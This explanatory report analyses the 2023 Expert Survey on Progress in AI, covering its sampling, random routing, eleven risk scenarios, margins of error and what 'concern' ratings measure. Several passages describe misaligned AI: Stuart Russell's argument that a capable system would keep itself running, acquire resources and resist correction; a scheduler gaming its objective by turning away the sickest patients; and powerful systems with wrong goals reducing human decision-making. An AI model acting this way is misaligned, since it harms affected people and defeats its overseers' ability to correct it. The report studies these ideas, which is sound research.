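# How AI researchers rated eleven AI dangers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

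## The 2023 survey and how it asked about risk

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about when machines will reach various abilities and what the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has sent it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, to people who publish AI research. A total of 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. About half rated how much concern eleven possible AI dangers deserve, from deepfakes to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and nearly all gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad.

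Of the eleven dangers, false information drew the widest concern, and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended ranked in the lower half. Yet the median answer put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Whether these answers conflict depends a good deal on what the researchers were asked and in what order.

### Who ran it and who paid

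Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every round. The 2023 team also included Julia Fabienne Sandkühler of the psychology department at the University of Bonn and Jan Brauner of the computer science department at Oxford. Bonn's ethics committee approved the study, and the team preregistered it, filing their plan for the survey and its analysis in advance.

The results first appeared in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025, under the same title but with a longer list of authors (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Both versions give the same percentages for the most worrying scenarios. At the launch, AI Impacts called theSurvey probably the biggest ever of AI researchers, but *What are AI researchers worried about?*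 (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) has since reported on a larger one, with more than 4,000 researchers.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on catastrophic risks from AI, funded the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, Grace responds to the concern that the survey leans towards its funders' beliefs. Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so nobody had much reason to please a particular donor. Much of the money went to paying respondents, to encourage people with no special interest in AI risk to take part.

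That is partly the team's account of its own motives, and readers will trust it to different degrees. The open materials are better protection, because anyone can download the anonymised answers and the full set of questions. In December 2024, survey co-author Ben Weinstein-Raun posted a reanalysis with open-source code on the AI Impacts blog. But a reanalysis cannot change which eleven dangers the team chose to describe or how it phrased them.

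### The invitation list

To build its contact list, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Five of the six are conferences because machine-learning researchers publish most of their work there. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of these people (92%) and wrote to all of them.

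This is a fairly strict way to define an expert. The team did not pick people by reputation, and each invitation carried a private link, so the questionnaire did not spread from colleague to colleague. But the definition excludes engineers who build AI products and publish nothing at these venues.

The 2022 survey covered only two venues, NeurIPS and ICML. It went to a random half of the researchers who had published there, because the team was sharing the addresses it had collected with another survey, and 738 people answered. Grace and colleagues checked whether the four venues added in 2023 might distort comparisons between the two years, and found that respondents from those venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

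According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team randomly selected two pilot groups of 1,003 people and invited both on October 11, offering $50 to only one of them. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group, invited the remaining 18,000 or so people on October 15, and closed the survey on October 24. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that neither a strong interest in AI risk nor impatience with the subject would determine who took part. Of the people with working addresses, 15% responded, and the median respondent took about 15 minutes.

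### The scenario question

The ranking of dangers comes from a single block of the questionnaire. Respondents read eleven short descriptions of things that might go wrong and rated each as deserving no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Before sending out the survey, the team tested its new questions on AI researchers and students, who explained aloud how they understood each one.

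The scenario question was one of those new ones. Most of the 2023 questionnaire repeats the 2016 and 2022 rounds almost word for word, so AI Impacts can track over seven years how opinion has changed on, for example, the probability of extremely bad outcomes. The scenario question has no earlier answers to compare, so the surveys can't show whether OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds pushed false information up the list. The 2024 round could provide a first comparison if it kept the question, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as coming soon.

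Respondents saw the eleven descriptions as a list without headings. Sorting the dangers by where the harm comes from makes the answers easier to discuss, but the survey has no terms for these groups, so this report needs its own.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group uses it to help design a virus.

Structural harm comes from the way AI changes an economy or a society, and it can happen without a malicious user or a system with the wrong goals. For example, if machines take over nearly all work, most people could lose their economic power even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

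A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, if a hospital tells a scheduling system only to cut waiting times, the system may do so by turning away the sickest patients.

The last of these ideas is the least familiar. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, about 1,300 respondents judged an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for taking it seriously. The argument concerns a system that controls *n* variables but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Nothing in the objective keeps the other *n* − *k* variables at sensible values, so the system will push any of them to an extreme if doing so improves the objective even slightly. In the hospital example, the patients' health is one of the variables the objective leaves out.

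The argument so far concerns bad scheduling. Russell reaches a worse conclusion by adding the premise that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Such a system would resist correction. Two of the eleven scenarios describe misaligned AI of roughly this kind. In one, wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe, and in the other, systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions.

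Some scenarios are hard to sort. The one on false information seems to fit best under misuse because it mentions deepfakes, which people usually make to deceive. But a chatbot that invents facts also spreads falsehoods, without anyone intending it. Respondents did not have to decide which case they meant.

### The probability questions

Two other parts of the questionnaire bear on risk, and respondents answered both with percentages. One concerns high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The definition dates from earlier rounds, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) states that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. HLMI could therefore exist while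 every hospital still employed human surgeons, provided that machines could do the surgeons' work, and everyone else's, better and for less money.

For the question on the overall value of HLMI, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other part deals with extinction directly. Each respondent gave a probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which this report calls an "extinction-level outcome". The question had three versions. One covered any AI cause, another covered only human inability to control advanced AI systems ("loss of control"), and the third covered any AI cause within the next 100 years.

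| Question | Answers in 2023 | Time span | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven scenarios | 1,345 | Next thirty years | One of four levels of concern for each scenario |
| Overall value of HLMI | 2,704 | Long run, assuming HLMI exists | Probabilities for five outcomes, adding to 100% |
| Extinction-level outcome, any AI cause | 1,321 | No limit | One probability |
| Extinction-level outcome, loss of control | 661 | No limit | One probability |
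| Extinction-level outcome, any AI cause, dated | 655 | Next 100 years | One probability |

The ratings and the probabilities cover different time spans, which affects how they can be compared. The ratings cover the thirty years from October 2023, a period ending in 2053. The respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2047, so this period includes only a few years in which very capable machines might exist. A researcher who expects misaligned AI to become dangerous in 2090 could consistently choose "a little concern" for that scenario and give extinction a 10% probability.

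### Random routing

Most of the counts in the table are well below 2,778. AI Impacts has explained more than once that this is not because respondents skipped the questions they found silly or alarming.

At each stage, the survey software randomly assigned each respondent to one of several questions or versions of a question. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and the scenario question went to about half. For the extinction question, about half received the version that covered any AI cause and set no deadline, and about a quarter received each of the other two. Together the three versions account for 2,637 people, or 95% of everyone who answered any question. The value question went to nearly everyone, and respondents had to answer it to continue. Excluding demographic questions, write-in questions and questions that depended on an earlier answer, respondents answered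 an average of 96% of the questions they saw, and even the most-skipped question was answered by 90% of those who saw it.

The team routed respondents this way to keep the questionnaire short and to test whether wording changes the answers, which it sometimes does by a lot. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a combined answer of 17 years away, while the combined answer from those asked for the chance of HLMI by fixed future years reached 50% at 34 years. Given that gap, it made sense to ask about extinction in more than one way.

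Random routing costs some precision. By the usual formula, a share near one half carries a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points with 1,345 answers, and about 3.8 points with 655. It introduces no slant, however, since chance alone decided who saw what. Each group is a fair sample of the 2,778, so the people who answered about loss of control should differ from those who answered about any AI cause only by luck. (Whether the 2,778 resemble the researchers who never replied is a separate matter, and routing does nothing for it.)

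The survey also randomly assigned questions at each stage independently of the other stages, except that each person kept the same wording of the forecasting questions throughout. Roughly half of each extinction group should therefore have rated the scenarios as well. That would be about 640 of those asked about any AI cause without a deadline, and about 320 of those asked about loss of control. Each of these people's ratings can be compared with the probability the same person gave.

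### The order of the questions

The scenario question came second, the value question third, and the extinction question last. Respondents who rated the scenarios therefore did so before any question had mentioned extinction, which first appears in the value question, as the example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

The question order in 2023 rules out one possible explanation of the ranking. If the survey had asked about extinction first, respondents might have rated the scenarios on misaligned AI higher because extinction was on their minds, or rated hiring bias lower because it looked small by comparison.

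It does not protect the probabilities in the same way. The scenario group read about engineered viruses, population control and AI systems with the wrong goals before answering the extinction question, and any of these could have influenced their estimates. The other half had not read the list. Because the split was random, comparing the two halves' extinction answers in the public data would show whether reading the list made a difference.

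## The eleven scenarios and how respondents rated them

About 1,160 of the 1,345 researchers who rated the scenarios chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for false information, more than for any other scenario. More than 400 chose one of those ratings for the scenario that worried the fewest people.

The combined share is the percentage of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" for a scenario, and these respondents count as concerned about it. The extreme share is the percentage who chose "extreme". Grace and colleagues state the combined share for six scenarios. Their chart ranks all eleven from the largest extreme share to the smallest but doesn't label the bars with figures, so the table gives each scenario's rank. The scenarios are in AI Impacts' own wording, slightly shortened, and the figures in brackets are margins of error in percentage points.

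| Place by extreme share | Scenario | Combined share | Place by combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% (±1.9) | 1 |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | 79% (±2.2) | 2 |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% (±2.4) | 3 (tied) |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | 71% (±2.4) | 5 |
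| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses) | 73% (±2.4) | 3 (tied) |
| 6 | Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse, e.g. discrimination by gender or race in hiring | Over 30% | 6 or lower |
| 7 | A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | Over 30% | 6 or lower |
| 8 | People interact with other humans less because they spend more time with AI systems | Over 30% | 6 or lower |
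| 9 | Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless | 47% (±2.7) | 7 or lower |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | Over 30% | 6 or lower |
| 11 | Near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives | Over 30% | 6 or lower |

Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that more than half of respondents were concerned about six scenarios, which narrows down the five entries listed only as "over 30%". Five of the six are the scenarios at 71% and above. Economic powerlessness reached only 47%, so the sixth must be one of the five "over 30%" entries, and the other four must lie between 30% and 50%. Hiring bias is the most likely candidate because it ranks sixth by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned, though the ranking may differ between levels of concern.

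### Concern about most of the list

By these bounds, the average respondent was concerned about roughly six or seven of the eleven scenarios. The top five combined shares add up to 382 percentage points, and economic powerlessness brings the total to 429. The unidentified sixth scenario adds between 50 and 71 points, and the remaining four add between 30 and 50 each, for a total of roughly 600 to 700 points.

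Respondents could express this much concern because they didn't have to choose between dangers, and could mark all eleven as extreme, or none. Percentages are much lower when people are forced to choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that worried them most out of 24, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. A share of 30% in the 2023 survey is therefore a weaker sign of concern than it might seem, and a low place on the list doesn't show that researchers dismissed a danger.

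At the launch of the results, AI Impacts described the lowest level of concern for any scenario as "at least a third" of participants (a third would be about 450 people). The paper says more than 30%, which is consistent with that.

Respondents could also add a danger of their own under "other". Only 115 did so, and 75% of them rated it as deserving substantial or extreme concern. This figure isn't comparable with the 73% for authoritarian control, because people seldom write in a danger that doesn't worry them, and the remaining 1,230 respondents added nothing to rate. The 75% amounts to about 86 people, or 6% of everyone who rated the scenarios. AI Impacts obscured this at the launch by including "other" among the dangers that worried at least a third of participants.

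The blogger thezvi argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that "other" should probably be the biggest worry, because the eleven descriptions leave so much out. Few respondents used the option to make that point, but an optional box is easy to skip, so the rest did not necessarily find the list complete.

For each scenario, between 2 and 22 people replied "I don't understand", and Grace and colleagues excluded those replies from the results. Even 22 is less than 2% of the group. If 22 people had given that reply for the false-information scenario, counting them all as unconcerned would lower its combined share from 86% to about 85%.

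### Two ways to order the dangers

The same five scenarios rank highest by combined share and by extreme share, and the top two are in the same order. By combined share, the scenario of dangerous groups making powerful tools ties with authoritarian control for third place, ahead of inequality. By extreme share, it falls to fifth, behind both.

The scenario that includes engineered viruses ranks lower when only "extreme" answers are counted, and more respondents chose "extreme" for inequality than for this scenario. That is a little surprising, because a deliberate epidemic could kill a great many people, while inequality is a more familiar and gradual harm. Some respondents may have thought inequality more likely, since a rating of concern can reflect how probable a harm is as well as how bad it would be.

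Inequality has a larger share of "extreme" answers than dangerous groups but a smaller combined share, so it must have a smaller share of "substantial" answers. The difference is at least the gap between the combined shares, which is about two points. Many researchers evidently took threats such as engineered viruses seriously but did not give them the highest rating.

Neither order is the correct one. One alternative to choosing a cut-off is to score the answers from 0 for "no concern" to 3 for "extreme" and take the average. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the average score works out as the sum of three shares:

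average score = (share who chose at least "a little") + (combined share) + (extreme share)

Dangerous groups gain about 0.02 over inequality from the combined share, but inequality gains something back from the extreme share. If equal numbers chose "no concern" for each, inequality scores higher only when its lead in the extreme share is more than two percentage points. The scoring also assumes that the step from "substantial" to "extreme" equals the step from "a little" to "substantial". If extreme concern counted for much more, inequality would score higher with a smaller lead.

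False information ranks first by both measures. In response to the chart, thezvi complained that researchers' worries are "in all the wrong places", with deepfakes at the top. That complaint does not depend on how Grace and colleagues sorted the chart.

The two scenarios about misaligned AI rank seventh and tenth by share of extreme ratings. At most one of them worried more than half of respondents, because only one scenario outside the top five did, but over 400 people were concerned about each. These figures don't show how many were concerned about at least one of the two. That total could be well above either scenario's own share if the two worried largely different people. For example, a researcher might fear a sudden catastrophe from a system with badly set goals but see little danger in a gradual loss of human influence over decisions, or the reverse. Near-full automation of labor also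 appears twice, once for its effect on people's economic power and once for its effect on their sense of purpose. The order might look different if AI Impacts had merged such pairs.

### Breadth and intensity

The combined share measures how many people are concerned, not how worried they are, though newspaper-style rankings of "top AI fears" can make it easy to confuse the two. In an invented example, 100 researchers rate two dangers. For the first, 65 choose "substantial" and 5 choose "extreme". For the second, 20 choose "substantial" and 30 choose "extreme". The first danger looks far more worrying because its combined share is 70%, compared with 50% for the second, but six times as many people gave the second the highest rating.

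The extreme share alone doesn't isolate intensity either, because a danger that worries nearly everyone will get many "extreme" answers from the number of concerned people alone. A better measure is the extreme share divided by the combined share, which gives the proportion of concerned respondents who chose the highest level. In the invented example, this proportion is 7% for the first danger and 60% for the second.

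On this measure, authoritarian control drew more intense concern than dangerous groups did, because it has more "extreme" answers while their combined shares are equal to the nearest point. Inequality also drew more intense concern than dangerous groups, with more "extreme" answers from slightly fewer concerned people. The comparison between false information and authoritarian control is less clear. False information has the larger extreme share, but its combined share is also 13 points higher, which alone could explain the difference.

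The distinction matters most for the misaligned-AI scenarios, which could plausibly worry a small group of respondents intensely. The catastrophe scenario has a larger extreme share than economic powerlessness, which ranks two places lower. If the catastrophe scenario's combined share is below 47%, the respondents concerned about it were more intensely concerned than those worried about powerlessness. If its combined share is higher, either group could have been more intensely concerned. The public data would be enough to settle the question.

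People use strong words differently, which makes it hard to compare one person with another using this measure of intensity. A cautious respondent's "substantial" may express as much worry as someone else's "extreme". The problem is smaller when comparing scenarios, because the same people rated all eleven, and somebody who avoids "extreme" probably avoids it throughout the list.

### Sampling error

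A different random half of the respondents would have produced slightly different percentages. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For false information, *p* is 0.86 and *n* is 1,345, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1204. Dividing by 1,345 and taking the square root gives about 0.0095, or 0.95 of a percentage point, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of ±1.9 points. The same steps give ±2.4 points for a share of 73%. The margin is widest at 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. Using 1,323 people instead of 1,345, to allow for the largest number of excluded answers, changes the margins only in the second decimal place.

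These margins are too wide for estimating only what all 2,778 respondents would have said. The 1,345 make up nearly half of that group, so the sampling error is smaller. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √((2,778 − 1,345)/(2,778 − 1)), or about 0.72, so ±2.4 becomes ±1.7. The uncorrected margin is better for claims about AI researchers in general, though it doesn't account for people who never replied.

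The margin also affects which scenarios can be said to have worried a majority. Economic powerlessness, at 47%, has a range of 44.3% to 49.7%, which ends just below half. But the published figure is rounded, and if the unrounded share were 47.4%, the range would reach slightly past 50%. It therefore matters little which side of half this scenario fell on.

### Why 73% and 71% need a paired test

The dangerous groups scenario leads the inequality scenario by two percentage points in combined share, and each figure has a margin of ±2.4. The same people rated both scenarios, so the overlap between the two ranges does not show that they are tied.

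If two separate groups of 1,345 had each rated one scenario, the errors in the two shares would be unrelated, and the margin of error on the gap between them would be about ±3.4 points. When the same group rates both scenarios, part of the error cancels out. For example, a sample with too many worried respondents would inflate both shares but might barely change the gap.

A paired test makes use of this by looking only at people who gave the two scenarios different answers. Anyone concerned about both, or about neither, adds nothing to the gap. Let *b* be the share of respondents concerned about dangerous groups but not inequality, and *c* the share concerned about inequality but not dangerous groups. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its margin of error is

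1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

A gap of two points means about 27 people, but the published percentages don't show how many respondents were concerned about only one of the two scenarios. If 100 people were concerned only about dangerous groups and 73 only about inequality, the margin would be ±1.9 points and the gap would just pass the test. If those numbers were 250 and 223, the margin would be ±3.2 points and the gap could easily be chance.

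The gap passes the test only if no more than about 14% of respondents, or roughly 190 people, were concerned about exactly one of the two dangers. That would require a correlation of about 0.65 between the answers on the two scenarios (where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always go together). This seems high, because people who worry about terrorists with engineered viruses need not worry about an unequal economy, even if some respondents worry about everything. Rounding adds uncertainty, because the true gap could be anywhere from one to three points. Without the test result, it is safest to treat dangerous groups, authoritarian control and inequality as tied for third place by combined share.

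The top two places are much more certain. False information, at 86%, leads the manipulation of public opinion, at 79%, by seven points. Since these percentages add up to 165%, at least 65% of respondents must have been concerned about both, leaving at most 21% concerned only about false information and 14% only about manipulation. Even then, the seven-point lead has a margin of error of ±3.1 points. By the same reasoning, manipulation's six-point lead over the scenarios at 73% has a margin of at most ±3.7 points, and both leads would remain after allowing for rounding.

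The ranking by share of extreme ratings requires the same caution as the gap between 73% and 71%. It doesn't show how far apart neighboring scenarios are, and the drop of dangerous groups from joint third to fifth could be due to a few dozen answers. Testing every possible pair also requires stronger evidence than usual, because eleven scenarios make 55 pairs, and at the 95% level about one in twenty comparisons between equally worrying dangers will show a difference by chance.

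## What a rating of "concern" measures

People can agree on every fact about a danger and still disagree about how much concern it deserves. Respondents may call a scenario concerning because they think it is likely or because they think it would be disastrous. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these two reasons.

### Likelihood and severity

Risk analysts often combine likelihood and severity by multiplying them:

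expected harm = probability × size of the harm

In an invented example, AI-assisted fraud has a 95% chance of costing $10 billion, and an AI error that brings down a continent's power grid has a 1% chance of costing $950 billion. The expected harm is $9.5 billion in both cases. Suppose 100 researchers accept these figures but disagree about what "concern" means.

| What they judge by | Researchers (invented) | Rating for fraud | Rating for grid failure |
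|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 50 | Extreme | A little |
| Severity | 20 | A little | Extreme |
| Expected harm | 30 | Substantial | Substantial |

The combined share is 80% for fraud and 50% for the grid failure. This 30-point gap arises even though the people disagree only about what "concern" means. If 50 people had judged by severity and 20 by likelihood, the grid failure would have led by 30 points.

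Real respondents also disagree about the facts, and the published results don't show how many read the question in each way. The "I don't understand" option doesn't help much, because two people who both find the wording clear may still interpret it differently. Someone who judges by likelihood could, without contradiction, give extinction a 5% probability and choose "a little concern" for the scenarios that might lead to it.

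Respondents may have considered likelihood when rating their concern. Grace and colleagues compare the 47% for economic powerlessness with two 2023 polls of the public, in which 50% (YouGov) and 68% (Harvard CAPS/Harris) were concerned about AI causing unemployment. They suggest that the survey's figure may be lower partly because its scenario is more extreme, and people consider extreme scenarios less likely. If so, respondents were less concerned about a worse outcome because they thought it less likely. But the two polls don't fit this pattern, because concern was higher in the Harris poll, where the question was about "mass unemployment", than in the YouGov poll, where it was only about jobs being replaced. The comparison is weak evidence either way, since different people were answering different questions.

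### Neglect and tractability

A respondent might also rate a danger by how little anyone is doing about it. A threat that specialist agencies already address with large budgets would then deserve less additional concern than an equally serious one that governments ignore.

A respondent might also consider whether anything can be done about the danger, which could raise or lower the rating. Someone who thinks nobody can stop deepfakes may find them more alarming, or may decide that worrying about them is pointless.

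Elsewhere in the questionnaire, researchers did distinguish between how important a problem is and how valuable it is to work on now. AI Impacts asked three questions about Russell's argument on badly specified objectives. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 30% thought it less valuable. Most (57%) considered it harder than other problems.

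At least 23% of respondents must therefore have thought the problem very important without thinking it more valuable to work on now. Some may have thought it was too hard or too early to work on, and others that enough people were already working on it. A single rating of concern cannot record both judgments. These respondents could choose "extreme" because the problem matters, or "a little" because they would rather see the effort go elsewhere.

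### The top of the scale

"Extreme" was the highest rating, so a respondent who chose it for deepfakes could not give a higher one to a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. The two ratings would be identical even if the respondent thought the catastrophe was a thousand times worse after allowing for its lower probability.

This matters most for dangers with no obvious upper limit. Suppose one researcher expects an engineered virus to kill 100,000 people and another expects it to kill a billion. Both may well choose "extreme", and the survey would then count their answers the same, although the second estimate would dominate the group's average in a calculation of expected harm.

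Better definitions can reduce the problem without removing it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked about likelihood and severity separately and defined each level of harm, but its top level covers everything from about a million deaths to human extinction.

### Rating and ranking

Respondents rated each of the eleven dangers separately instead of ranking them, and the order comes from comparing the percentages afterwards. The 86% for false information therefore doesn't mean that 86% of respondents put it first. Even those who marked it "extreme" could have marked another scenario "extreme" and worried more about that one.

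The combined share works like approval voting, in which voters tick every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most ticks wins. The winner may be the favorite of very few voters. In an invented case, 86 of 100 researchers choose "substantial" for false information and the other 14 choose "a little". Half of the 100 choose "extreme" for engineered viruses and "a little" for authoritarian control, and the other half do the reverse. False information ranks first with 86%, compared with 50% for each of the other two, even though every researcher is more worried about one of the others. The actual results are less stark, since false information also drew the most "extreme" ratings.

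The individual answers in the public data give only a partial ranking of each respondent's concerns. Anyone who rates all eleven scenarios on the four levels must put at least three on the same level. Even someone who spreads them as evenly as possible leaves 10 of the 55 pairs of scenarios tied, and someone who marks six scenarios "substantial" leaves at least 17 tied. The team would have needed a separate question to learn which danger each person considers worst.

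### The thirty-year window

The two misaligned-AI scenarios may have ranked lower because respondents expected such systems to arrive after the thirty-year window. That can't be the whole explanation, because the forecast Grace and colleagues built from 1,714 answers gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, both within the window.

The scenarios also don't require HLMI. They describe powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and a system could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe while still being worse than people at some tasks, such as plumbing.

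The 2047 date is less certain than it looks, though, because it combines answers to two versions of the HLMI question. Separately, those answers correspond to 2040 and 2057, and the later date falls outside the window. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) argues that turning such answers into a forecast takes several judgment calls, and makes some of them differently. Adamczewski pools the HLMI answers with answers about automating all occupations and reports the median expert's forecast. *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* quotes the result, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On these figures, most of the probability lies beyond 2053.

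Some respondents may also have taken "very powerful" AI systems to mean machines far more capable than HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked 282 people to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machines would then become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. If HLMI arrived in 2047, only six years of the window would remain, so machines of that kind might well arrive after it closed.

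The time horizon could therefore partly explain the lower ratings. But even a 20% chance of such capable machines would alarm anyone who thought the machines would probably have harmful goals and escape correction, so respondents who chose "a little concern" presumably also doubted some other step in the scenario.

Answers to another question suggest which step respondents doubted. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043, well inside the window, would have each of eleven traits. According to Grace and colleagues, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Many researchers apparently expected AI to surprise its makers but were less convinced that it would seek power, the more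 worrying behavior. That doubt about what the systems will do would lower the ratings even if everyone expected HLMI by 2040.

The public data can be used to test directly whether the horizon explains the lower ratings. The survey software assigned questions independently, so about 830 people should have both forecast HLMI and rated the scenarios. If the horizon is the explanation, people who expected HLMI early should have rated misaligned AI much higher than those who expected it late. Similar ratings from the two groups would mean that something else explains the lower ratings.

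### The date for full automation

The thirty-year window may matter more for the two scenarios about near-full automation of labor. In the survey, 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this "full automation of labor" a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 63 years after the window closes. A respondent who expected human work to last into the next century could easily have given both scenarios a low rating for the window, even if they thought mass economic powerlessness would be very bad.

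The 2116 date is hard to reconcile with 2047 for HLMI. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and say they don't know the cause.

They offer several possible explanations. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. (The largest group of answers, 91 in all, named jobs in computing and mathematics.) Thinking about particular jobs, especially the hardest ones to automate, may have made automation seem slower. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues add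 that some people may have thought of physical work only when considering occupations, or may have given the date when employers would replace their workers, although the question was about feasibility.

The last possibility, that respondents were forecasting adoption, would make 2116 more relevant to the scenario ratings, because adoption is close to what the scenarios describe. A machine that can do people's jobs reduces their economic power only if employers use it to replace them.

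However, the scenarios as worded require only near-full automation, which could come decades before a machine masters the last few occupations. If machines took over 95% of jobs by 2050, most people might well be economically powerless, even if surgeons kept working until 2116. The date for full automation is therefore a plausible reason why these two scenarios ranked low, but a weaker one than the 63 years suggest. About 375 people should have both forecast full automation and rated the scenarios, which is enough for a rough check.

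### What a high share supports

The combined share of 86% supports the conclusion that AI researchers widely agreed false information deserved serious attention. This holds whatever each respondent meant by "concern", because anyone who chose "substantial", whether for the danger's likelihood or its severity, thought it merited more than a little worry. The same reasoning applies to the misaligned-AI scenarios, where the combined shares are smaller.

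Changes over time would also be informative. If a later round asked a similar group the same question, the mix of meanings respondents gave to "concern" would probably stay about the same, so a large rise or fall in one scenario's share would be hard to attribute to the ambiguity.

A respondent could choose "extreme" for false information because they expect deepfakes to steadily damage elections and courts for thirty years, while believing that deepfakes will never cause anything like a global disaster. Only some of the eleven scenarios mention catastrophe, and the one on false information does not. The survey had no question about how likely any scenario was to end in catastrophe, so the ratings don't show that researchers consider false information the most likely route to one.

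False information's top place also doesn't mean it should get the most money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. A concern rating gives neither the impact nor the likelihood. A funder would also want to know what each extra dollar could achieve, which depends on how much others already spend and whether anyone has a promising remedy. An extra million dollars might do more good on the seventh-ranked danger than on the first if hardly anyone works on the seventh.

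The survey did ask one question about priorities, and 70% of the 1,329 people who answered it wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But AI Impacts defined AI safety research as any research aimed primarily at minimizing potential risks from AI, so a respondent who wanted better deepfake detection and one who wanted to keep powerful systems under human control could both have answered "much more".

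## Why misuse scenarios drew the widest concern

AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to explain their ratings, so any reason offered for the order of the scenarios is a hypothesis. It also isn't obvious that misuse drew the widest concern, since the team never sorted the scenarios into groups and several fit more than one.

### Sorting the eleven scenarios

The table puts each scenario in the group that suits its wording best and notes any reading that would move it elsewhere.

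| Scenario | Group | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Misuse | Structural harm, if chatbots invent facts and nobody means to deceive |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Misuse | Misaligned AI or structural harm |
| Authoritarian control | Misuse | None |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | Misuse | None |
| Economic inequality | Structural harm | Misuse, if the owners of AI deliberately shut others out |
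| Biased AI systems | Structural harm | Misaligned AI, if a system learns a preference its makers didn't want |
| Less contact between people | Structural harm | None |
| Automation leaving people economically powerless | Structural harm | None |
| Automation leaving people without meaning | Structural harm | None |
| Catastrophe from badly set goals | Misaligned AI | None |
| Powerful systems with the wrong goals reducing humans' role | Misaligned AI | Structural harm, if people hand over decisions bit by bit |

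Manipulation of public opinion is the hardest scenario to classify because its description, "AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends", includes no human culprit. A government that used AI to run thousands of fake accounts would be misusing it. But a video site's recommendation system might push viewers towards extreme opinions because extreme videos keep them watching, without anyone at the company intending it. This is close to Russell's point about objectives that leave out something people care about. Some respondents may also have pictured a system that persuades people for its own purposes.

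Three of the five scenarios with the highest combined shares are misuse, or four if opinion manipulation counts. Inequality is not misuse under either count, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Counting only scenarios whose wording includes a malicious person would leave just authoritarian control and dangerous groups.

Official definitions can be even narrower. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) quotes a British description of misuse whose examples are biological and cyber attacks, dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. Only the survey's scenario about dangerous groups closely matches this description.

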